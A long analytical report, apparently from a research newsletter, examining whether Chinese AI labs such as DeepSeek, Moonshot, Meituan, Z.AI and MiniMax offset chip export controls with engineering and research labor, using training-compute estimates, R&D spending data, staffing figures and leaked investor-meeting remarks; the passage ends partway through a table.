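K3 also changes how information moves between layers. Each layer normally receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. In K3, each layer can draw selectively on those outputs, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Another change, Per-Head Muon, applies the Muon optimizer to each attention head separately.

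Moonshot says in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that K3's new design, together with better data and training methods, gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of training compute as K2 did. It also acknowledges that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot's figure compares K3 with the company's own previous model, so it doesn't show whether K3 is more efficient than the American models of its time.

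K3 also appears to have used much more compute than K2. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026), a joint analysis by a newsletter and a hardware specialist, estimates K3's main training run at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate relies on an assumed amount of training text, because Moonshot had not disclosed the figure. For K2, the usual rule of thumb (six times active parameters times training tokens) gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If both figures are roughly right, Moonshot increased its training compute eightfold while improving efficiency 2.5-fold, so its engineering mainly helped it make good use of more compute, rather than substitute for compute it lacked.

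Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing low-level chip code. DeepSeek's engineers became famous for this kind of work, but at Moonshot part of it is now done by a model that itself needs compute.

### Workarounds and general savings

Some of these methods compensate for the limits of restricted chips and are of little use to a lab with unrestricted ones. Others reduce the compute a model needs on any hardware.

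| Method | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Four-machine routing limit | Mostly a workaround | It fits the model to the H800 cluster's links, and DeepSeek later dropped it |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism in training | Mostly a workaround | The technique is inefficient on the H800's slower internal links |
| DualPipe and custom communication code | Mixed | Slow links made them urgent, but experts on different machines create traffic on any chip |
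| FP8 training | General, with some chip-specific code | Any lab gains from smaller numbers; Blackwell builds in part of the method |
| Latent and sparse attention | General | They cut memory use or arithmetic on any chip |
| Fine-grained experts | General | They cut arithmetic per token on any chip |
| GRPO | General | It removes a large model from memory |
| Muon | General | It gets more learning from each token |

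By this count, the general savings account for most of the reduction in arithmetic and nearly all of the reduction in memory. They are also the savings that a richer rival can copy.

The gap in effective compute between a rich lab and a poor one is

gap = (C_rich × A_rich) / (C_poor × A_poor)

where C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms. Suppose the rich lab has 10^26 FLOP for training, the poor lab has 10^25, and their algorithms are equally good. If the poor lab's engineers triple its efficiency, the gap falls from 10 to 3.3. When the rich lab adopts the same method, the gap returns to 10. Both labs now have better models than before, but the poor lab is as far behind in effective compute as when it started. To stay level, it would need to keep a tenfold lead in methods that its rival doesn't use, which is difficult for a lab that publishes them.

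The rich lab can't gain from copying a workaround for a chip restriction, because its chips don't have the problem. But a workaround can only recover the performance that the restriction took away. If slow links waste 30% of the poor lab's chip time, a perfect workaround makes the lab 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as productive. That narrows a tenfold gap to a sevenfold one, and further work on the links can't narrow it any more.

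Two things could weaken this conclusion. First, rich labs may be slow to adopt new methods, which gives the inventor a temporary lead. Second, Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argues that Chinese labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they were short of it, while American labs at first used more compute (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, *Fortune*). His argument is plausible, but it only explains why Chinese labs found these methods first, and American labs can learn them from the same papers.

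Some methods may help small training runs more than large ones, which would narrow the gap even after every lab adopted them. Other methods could widen it. Sparse attention, for example, saves the most compute on very long texts, and labs with a lot of compute can process more of those.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent trained on H20s. Tencent used a mixture of experts, a 16-bit number format from Google, and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that spreads a model over many chips. American university labs rely on similar methods when they can't get the best hardware. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has made chip thresholds futile.

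The labs' papers are good evidence that research labor can undermine export controls if the aim is to keep Chinese labs from ever reaching some fixed level of capability, because general savings reduce the compute needed to reach any level. They are much weaker evidence if the aim is to keep Chinese labs behind American ones, because the methods they describe came largely from American companies, which can run them on better chips.

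### Training on Chinese chips

If research labor can replace hardware, the effect should be clearest where engineers have to use worse chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares Nvidia's best chips with Huawei's best Ascend chips as of mid-2025. Nvidia's B200 could do three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 910C and had about two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

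Software widened the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is much older than Huawei's CANN, which developers described as unstable and badly documented. Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their training code and keep it running. Huawei was directly using labor to make up for worse hardware, although this work only got the chips working and did not increase their rated speed.

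The most ambitious result so far is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with about 48 billion parameters active per token. Meituan disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card reports that the run covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate the training compute at about 10^25 FLOP, around three times what the same method gives for DeepSeek-V3.

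Meituan did not name the chip, but said that it had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that it was probably Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, 50,000 Ascend 910Bs have the same theoretical peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as about 19,000 H100s.

Meituan's engineers adapted both the model and the cluster to these chips. They started from DeepSeek's published sparse attention, whose indexer reads from scattered locations in memory, and changed it to read more of the data in continuous stretches. They also let neighboring layers share the indexer's results and screened blocks of text before scoring individual tokens. A table of 135 billion parameters stores common sequences of tokens, so the model can look up some information instead of calculating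 it. The engineers divided the training work among the chips in six ways and grouped up to 48 machines into tightly connected units. Meituan says this layout alone raised training speed by about 30%.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. They assume the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed while running, a figure Huawei reported for another model, and allow for time lost to failures. On this estimate, each chip did about a fifth as much training per day as one of DeepSeek's H800s did for V3. The comparison is rough because Meituan has not published the length of the run or how efficiently it used the chips.

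The finished model is good but not at the frontier. In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that outside benchmarks put it close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The chips may not account for the whole gap, since Meituan's data and training methods could also be weaker.

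Newer Ascend chips have not closed the gap in training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, which has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth and does about five times as much arithmetic. They estimate the GB300's advantage at roughly three to one in serving users, where memory often matters more than arithmetic. They estimate it at eight to ten to one in training, because training also depends on how well thousands of chips work together. By that estimate, 50,000 950DTs do as much training as 5,000 to 6,250 GB300s.

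These ratios give a rough idea of how much further engineering could go. Of the eight-to-tenfold gap, a factor of five comes from arithmetic that the Ascend can't do. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from delays, failures, idle time and other problems that better software and networking might reduce. If Huawei and its customers eliminated this remaining factor, a GB300 would still be worth about five Ascends in training. To narrow the gap further, they would have to use their chips more efficiently than Nvidia's customers use theirs.

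Engineering has recovered much more compute in serving. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that ratio reasonable for serving, and think a fleet that size could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current users and much of its reinforcement learning. They also estimate that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300. Older Huawei chips take more work. The 910C doesn't support FP8 directly, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to another 8-bit format to run them on it.

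A lab can compensate for slower chips in training by using more of them or training for longer. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and failures. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. DeepSeek and Moonshot have some of the most capable engineers in China, yet they still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

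## How much compute it takes to invent an efficient method

A method that saves compute can take a lot of compute to invent. Latent attention makes a model cheaper to run, but DeepSeek could only confirm that by training models with and without it. It is hard to tell from the finished designs how much testing came first.

A chip shortage limits how far a lab can scale up the methods it invents. It also slows invention if testing new methods takes a lot of compute, but a lab with good researchers can keep inventing if the tests take little.

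### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the main run in which a model learns from text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, then added up the figures.

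The compute used to invent an efficient method varies widely. Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's published experiments on latent attention used about 4,000 times as much.

Nine innovations took almost no computation. Most are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. By Barnett's figures, researchers used a cluster about as fast as 480 H100s to test one method for dividing a model among chips.

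Among the other 27, the compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware that researchers used roughly doubled each year. Computation per dollar improves by only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were also spending more. That doesn't prove the extra spending was necessary, because researchers with larger clusters tended to run larger experiments, perhaps just because they had the compute.

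Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival states.

Most of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 limit are older. None of the eight from 2024 fit, and those eight include all five that DeepSeek developed itself.

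At 30% of their theoretical speed, eight H100s would need about two years to run the published experiments on latent attention. DeepSeek's cluster of about 2,000 H800s would need about three days. Together, the published experiments for all five DeepSeek innovations took roughly a sixth as much compute as V3's final training run. If that were all the compute needed to invent them, the chip controls would hardly have hindered the work.

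### The experiments that nobody published

The catalogue's figures don't include all the compute used to invent a method, as Barnett acknowledges. A lab that tries twenty versions of attention may publish only the one that worked. The catalogue also omits many later tests at larger scale, the inventions of closed labs, and everything after pretraining. But the figures aren't the minimum needed either, because researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments.

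Company budgets give a better idea of the total. MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went to the final training runs of released models and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

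| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute, relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times |
| Z.AI | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times |

The OpenAI figures cover 2024, the Z.AI figures cover the year to mid-2025, and the MiniMax figures cover the year to September 2025.

These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The rest of the money paid for synthetic training data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Chips also sit idle more during experiments, so experiments take a smaller share of the computation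 than of the spending.

Direct measurements also show that development can take more compute than final training runs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, tracked the chip-hours used for its open Olmo 3 models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that 82% went to experiments, failed runs and other development, up from about 50% in their earlier study. The share was 69% for pretraining and above 91% for every stage of post-training, the further training that turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Barnett's catalogue leaves out post-training, where experiments outweigh final runs the most. For Moshi, a speech model, the final models took less than 4% of the compute, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

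If DeepSeek split its compute the way MiniMax and Z.AI did, its other development work used three to seven times as much compute as V3's final run. That would be roughly 20 to 40 times what its papers report for the five innovations. The comparison is crude because it uses spending as a measure of compute and includes much work unrelated to those innovations, but it suggests that the papers report only a small part of the compute used to search for efficient methods.

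MiniMax and Z.AI used much of their compute for experiments. If researchers' judgment could replace most experiments, a lab short of chips would have good reason to run few of them and save its compute for a bigger final training run. Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. The share of compute MiniMax used for experiments fits that expectation, but Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's.

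Excluding final training runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on R&D compute as Z.AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax. The two Chinese companies may have managed with less because their researchers chose experiments unusually well, or because they relied on what other labs had already learned.

### A conflict with the estimates of σ

The spending data contradict Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute. By Denain and Wu's figures, development work other than final training runs cost three to nine times as much as those runs. The one-third figure comes from a press report that probably counted many experimental runs as training, but Whitfill and Wu applied it to the compute used to train released models.

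Their estimates of σ depend on how each company's inputs changed over time, so an error of the same size every year would not change them. But the ratio has probably risen. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which drew on older models such as GPT-3, put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, experiments and other development took about 20% more compute than the final run.

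If experiments did grow faster than final runs, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, 2.58, is probably too low. They acknowledge that their second estimate, close to zero, could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Methods differ greatly in how much they save, and some save more for a lab that already has a lot of compute.

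Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help at any scale. Compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even make them worse, and pay off in large ones. The study measures each method by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new one

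Gains are measured at equal performance. Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published results that the Transformer's gain was a factor of 20 to 50 and that a mixture of experts' was 7 to 11, and they classed both methods as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods all had gains below 2.

They then tested five of the seven in small language models, training each version for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

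| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Each token draws on only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | All attention heads share keys and values | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
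| Rotary embeddings | Encode how far apart tokens are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse and multi-query attention hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the two model sizes differ only about twofold and the experiments left out the Transformer and the mixture of experts, which had the largest estimated gains. The figures for the larger model are also slightly inconsistent. Both kinds of attention reached a lower error than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition.

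The compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model. If that pattern held at realistic model sizes, these methods would most help labs that can only do small training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, in experiments on models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

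The saving grows because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. For each design, the part of the error that more training can remove is roughly

error = k × C^(−a)

where C is compute and k and a are constants. If the exponent is a for the LSTM and b for the Transformer, the Transformer's saving grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). When b is larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by the same factor.

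If that factor is 1.6 and two labs with a tenfold difference in compute both adopt such a method, the gap in their effective compute grows from tenfold to 16-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that a better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could account for. The other changes to the Transformer that they tested gave small savings that were about the same at every scale. Because the experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute of the 2023 model, modest errors in the exponents would change the totals a great deal.

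Chinese labs also benefit from using the Transformer, but it helps most those who train at the largest scale. The evidence on mixture of experts, which matters more for DeepSeek's reputation, is unsettled. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving from the literature, but neither group tested it.

### Who finds the next method

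A method that helps only in large models may also be hard to discover without large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it could look mediocre or even harmful in small tests, and a lab that can't run bigger ones might drop it. The Transformer fits this argument poorly, because its inventors demonstrated a large gain with very little compute by today's standards.

Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with size) and reasoning models. It concedes that they may not have needed so much compute.

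Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may favor large runs because labs were scaling up quickly and had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones. A lab that expected a lasting compute shortage would look for ways to get more out of small runs, and might find them. It might also take more risks. Epoch AI notes that a failed design wastes much more money in a much larger training run, so rich labs may prefer methods they know.

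Sanderson and colleagues argue, however, that compute-rich labs may also find more of the compute-independent methods, because they can test many more ideas at small scale and automate more of the search. If discovering methods takes little compute, a compute-poor lab could keep inventing them, but it would need better ideas about what to test to invent them faster than its rivals.

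## Staff, pay and budgets: did the labs use more labor?

If labor made up for DeepSeek's missing chips, DeepSeek must have used a lot of it. In the earlier example of a tenfold cut in compute, a lab needs 2.8 times its rival's labor to match the rival's research if σ = 2, and 10 times if σ = 1. These multiples refer to the total number of people, not the number per chip.

The number of staff per unit of compute is a weaker test, because it rises when a lab loses chips even if the lab hires no one. According to the figures in the previous section, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.AI on R&D compute outside final training runs. Z.AI would therefore have more researchers per dollar of that compute unless OpenAI had more than about 24 times as many researchers. Any lab with little compute is likely to have a high ratio, even if its researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips.

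### How many people DeepSeek used

Only partial figures are available for DeepSeek's size. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it began with a few dozen people. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* cites an analysis of 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of its models, ending with V3 and R1.

Suppose those 172 people were DeepSeek's entire research staff when it built R1, and that it had a tenth of OpenAI's compute. Extra labor alone could then explain how DeepSeek kept up only if OpenAI had at most about 61 researchers at σ = 2, or 17 at σ = 1. OpenAI certainly had more. If the count misses half of DeepSeek's researchers, the limits rise only to about 120 and 34.

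This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek's rivals, because OpenAI's researchers also worked on things that DeepSeek did not. Liang has ruled out video generation, 3D and industry-specific products such as medical agents, according to the kuber.studio blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*. A fairer count would include only the people at OpenAI who worked on language and reasoning models, but there would have to be very few of them for substituting labor for compute to be the whole explanation.

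DeepSeek's staff don't seem to make up the difference with long hours either. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang told investors his researchers rarely work overtime and that assigned tasks should take no more than half their time. They can spend the rest on their own projects if compute is available.

DeepSeek has recently begun to hire much faster. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). It advertised 33 positions at the time and about 150 more in September (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans*, 2026).

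None of the September openings was for AI research. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) lists work on the company's research platform, but also on its online services and the interface it sells to developers. So doubling the headcount won't double the amount of research labor.

The timing doesn't suggest substitution either. DeepSeek announced the expansion weeks after raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), much of which it meant to spend on chips. A lab that was replacing chips with people would have hired most heavily while chips were scarce. But the timing is weak evidence against substitution, because a company with more money will usually buy more chips and hire more people, whatever the value of σ.

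### Cheap researchers and expensive chips

According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month. With two extra monthly payments a year, that is roughly $100,000 to $200,000, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. At market exchange rates, the American salaries are 1.75 to 3.5 times as high. Epoch AI puts them at around twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for purchasing power, but that adjustment reflects what researchers can buy with their salaries, so the market-rate comparison is the relevant one for a lab choosing between people and chips.

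Cheaper labor and more expensive compute should both lead a Chinese lab to use more people per chip. Suppose researchers in China cost half as much as in the United States and compute costs twice as much, which makes compute four times as expensive relative to labor. Suppose also that an American lab spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, as Ho and Whitfill guessed. If both labs have the same production function and choose the cheapest mix of labor and compute, the Chinese lab's choices depend on σ as follows.

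| σ | Labor per unit of compute, relative to the American lab | Compute's share of the Chinese lab's research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 33% |
| 1 | 4 times | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 80% |

The Chinese lab uses more labor per unit of compute in every row, including the one where the inputs are complements. Evidence that Chinese labs are more labor-intensive is therefore not enough to show that labor is a good substitute for chips. The size of the difference matters, and the budget share is especially useful evidence because it moves in one direction when σ is above 1 and in the other when σ is below 1.

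Z.AI spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025. At $175,000 per researcher, the table implies a research staff of about 2,500 at σ = 2, 620 at σ = 1 and 310 at σ = 0.5. A start-up with less than a twentieth of OpenAI's compute budget is unlikely to have employed 2,500 researchers, which counts against σ = 2. Either of the smaller numbers is plausible. The calculation depends on guesses about prices and American budgets. If Z.AI couldn't buy all the compute it wanted, all three numbers would be higher and σ = 2 would be even less likely.

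Salaries also leave out part of the cost of labor. DeepSeek's staff reportedly received valuable stock options around the time of the 2026 funding round, and American labs pay in equity too. The pay gap may partly reflect a difference in skill. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, since they can outbid everyone else. If so, DeepSeek's advantage in labor costs is smaller than it looks.

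### Young researchers trained in China

DeepSeek built its early models with inexperienced people. Of the 172 researchers in the analysis cited by LabIndex, more than 70% were under 30 and more than 70% had only a bachelor's or master's degree. Before 2025 the company hired almost no experienced professionals. Its September openings, however, asked for two to ten years of experience, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026).

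In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang described the staff as mostly recent graduates of top universities and doctoral students close to finishing. He said no one on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. He acknowledged that the field's 50 best people might all work elsewhere, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself. Liang was describing his own team, but the age and degree figures are consistent with his account.

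A supply of able graduates makes it easier for a lab to add the labor it would need to substitute people for chips. But researchers improve by running experiments. Liang reportedly told investors that Chinese researchers are as talented as American ones but develop more slowly, because fewer chips mean fewer experiments. If that is right, a chip shortage also makes the existing staff less productive. A formula that treats labor and compute as separate inputs leaves out this effect, so it overstates how easy substitution is.

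According to the 2024 interview, a young DeepSeek researcher came up with latent attention after reviewing how attention designs had evolved, and the company then formed a team that spent months making it work. The team also needed chips, and Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at the time without approval. That was generous for a lab supposedly short of compute, and it may have helped inexperienced researchers learn quickly.

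### The leaked investor meeting

Liang's remarks about the slower development of Chinese researchers come from a meeting with investors in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Two reports published before the leak suggest that he held such meetings. On 22 May, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had told investors he would put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of commercialization. In June, ChainCatcher's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026) mentioned a "four-hour meeting" and said that Liang's firmest condition for investors was that they not poach his staff.

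A Chinese transcript began circulating in July. The original WeChat post disappeared after about a day, according to kuber.studio. Partway through the transcript, the host asks the audience not to share the numbers. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes seen by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic.

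Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This makes it unlikely that the transcript was entirely made up, though a garbled account of a real meeting could have frustrated him as much as an accurate one.

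Several versions of the discussion exist, and they don't fully agree. Zhang puts DeepSeek's stated lag behind American labs at 12 to 18 months, while kuber.studio puts it at one to two years. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, translated a Chinese outlet's lightly edited text, which was compiled from more than three hours of discussion. The Low Down, a newsletter about Asia's digital economy, published only selected answers and warned that its translation might contain mistakes.

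Some passages are clearly garbled. In The Low Down's version, an investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level", and a note describes Miles as DeepSeek's training software. The investor more likely said "Mythos" and "Opus", two Anthropic models, which were transcribed incorrectly by software. The general meaning of Liang's answers is probably reliable, but individual words and numbers may not be.

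### What Liang said about labor

Liang's broadest claim was that the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications all result from computing power. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to Zhang. If labor were a good substitute for compute at the scale DeepSeek needed, a company with cheap and able researchers should have been able to close more of the gap by hiring. Liang evidently didn't think it could. But his claim is about the labor DeepSeek had used so far, and the company had only just decided to double its staff.

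Liang also said that salaries are a small share of spending. In the Chinese transcript, the remark follows a mention of American pay packages worth $100 million, and he seems to have meant that even at those salaries, American labs spend far more on compute. The remark is therefore not evidence of how DeepSeek divides its own budget. A small labor share at DeepSeek would point to a σ below 1, because labor is cheap in China and compute is expensive.

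Another exchange suggests that researchers can do some of the work with very few chips. An investor asked Liang how DeepSeek divides its researchers between open problems and predictable improvements. According to The Low Down, Liang replied that exploratory research mainly needs ideas and takes very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip, in which anyone can reach in but no one knows who will pull out a prize.

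The question was about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Liang said elsewhere in the meeting that DeepSeek had many promising ideas about it but hadn't made any of them work, so his example of research that needs few chips had not yet produced a usable method. In the Chinese transcript, he adds that tuning and releasing models and running experiments on efficiency do need resources, but The Low Down's translation omits this. His qualification fits the history of latent attention, where one person had the idea but a team had to test it. Labor may be enough to find ideas, but labor and compute are complements in testing them.

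Liang's other statement was that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, which means writing or checking the examples that a model learns from. He was probably speaking loosely, since he added that "you could say half our company" was doing it. Labeling needs skilled people and almost no chips. Better examples can improve a model without a larger training run, so to that extent labeling does save compute by using labor.

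But Liang said DeepSeek's researchers labeled data because the company couldn't afford to buy much high-quality labeling, which costs as much in China as in the United States. By this account, they were replacing paid annotators, so DeepSeek was substituting one kind of labor for another. Moving them to labeling may also have held up little other work if they had too few chips for other experiments, although Liang didn't say so. American labs label data too, and he said they had started earlier and with more money. He expected Chinese labs to handle the problem fairly well within a year, and thought time was the main constraint, more than money or chips.

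Liang had reasons to stress the shortage of compute. He was asking investors for billions of dollars and wanted to spend the money on chips as quickly as he could. A chip shortage also lets a founder blame supply, rather than his staff, for being behind. kuber.studio raises the possibility that the leak was deliberate, because it brought DeepSeek so much favorable coverage, but concludes that an investor probably just leaked it.

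Still, he had already told the interviewer in 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, that the problem was chip bans, not funding. He also contributed 20 billion yuan of his own to the 2026 round, more than any other investor. And he reportedly told the other investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all the new funding on compute, which he had little reason to invent while raising money.

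Liang was willing to pay a premium for chips, but only the size of that premium is informative about σ. As the earlier shadow-price example showed, a lab with too few chips will pay extra for more of them whatever the value of σ. The reports don't say how large a premium he would have accepted before hiring more researchers instead.

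## Comparing the capability lag with the compute gap

The most common argument that Chinese labs have made up for missing chips is that they are two or more years behind American labs in compute but only months behind in what their models can do, so they must get more out of each chip. The argument is attractive because it can be made without information about staff or experiments. However, it requires comparing a capability lag in months with a gap in compute, and the answer depends heavily on how that is done.

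### Exponential View's estimate

Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, and his colleague Hannah Petrovic made this argument in May 2026, after Azhar visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs with a group of American writers and investors. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of their post, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), the United States had three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. Azhar and Petrovic guess that about half of China's compute serves users, which would leave Chinese labs at the end of 2025 with roughly as much training compute as American labs had in mid-2023.

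If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. Azhar and Petrovic estimate the actual lag at 6 to 8 months. They conclude that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict.

The weak point is the baseline, which assumes that training efficiency stayed roughly constant. By the end of 2025, a Chinese lab with as much compute as an American lab had in mid-2023 could use newer methods, including better attention designs, sparser models and reasoning training. American labs could use them too, so some of the 4-to-7-fold gain is progress that everyone made and gives Chinese labs no advantage.

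On the other hand, the eightfold gap is between countries and may understate the gap between individual labs. Azhar and Petrovic point out that China's smaller supply is split among more companies. A single Chinese lab may therefore have much less than an eighth of the compute of OpenAI or Google, and would have to be more efficient than an eightfold gap would require.

### Converting months into compute

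A fairer calculation lets both sides use new methods. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If a follower's model matches what the leaders had L months ago, the leaders now have g^(L/12) times the follower's effective compute. If they also have R times its physical compute, then

relative efficiency = R / g^(L/12)

A result above 1 means that the follower gets more out of its compute than the leaders do.

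If the physical compute behind the leading models grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year (g = 13.5). A 7-month lag then equals a 4.6-fold gap in effective compute. A lab that trails by 7 months with a tenth of the leaders' compute would therefore be about 2.2 times as efficient as the leaders (10/4.6).

Under the same assumptions, a lab with average efficiency would be 10.6 months behind with a tenth of the compute and 9.6 months behind with an eighth. The frontier advances so fast that even these large compute gaps produce a lag of less than a year. Exponential View's figures, an eightfold compute gap and a 6-to-8-month lag, imply a relative efficiency of 1.4 to 2.2, well below 4 to 7.

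Liang Wenfeng's reported figures are less favorable to DeepSeek. In the unconfirmed minutes that Zhang describes, DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and uses about a twentieth of their compute. By the formula, DeepSeek would be 1.5 times as efficient as its rivals if the lag is 12 months, but only 0.4 times as efficient if it is 18 months. An equally efficient lab with that much compute would be about 14 months behind, near the middle of Liang's range.

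According to the minutes, DeepSeek also wants to cut its lag to three to six months. If it still had a twentieth of the leaders' compute, it would need to be 5 to 10 times as efficient as they are.

The growth rates are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. The table shows the relative efficiency of a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

| Growth in the leaders' effective compute | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
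|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year (no progress in algorithms) | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
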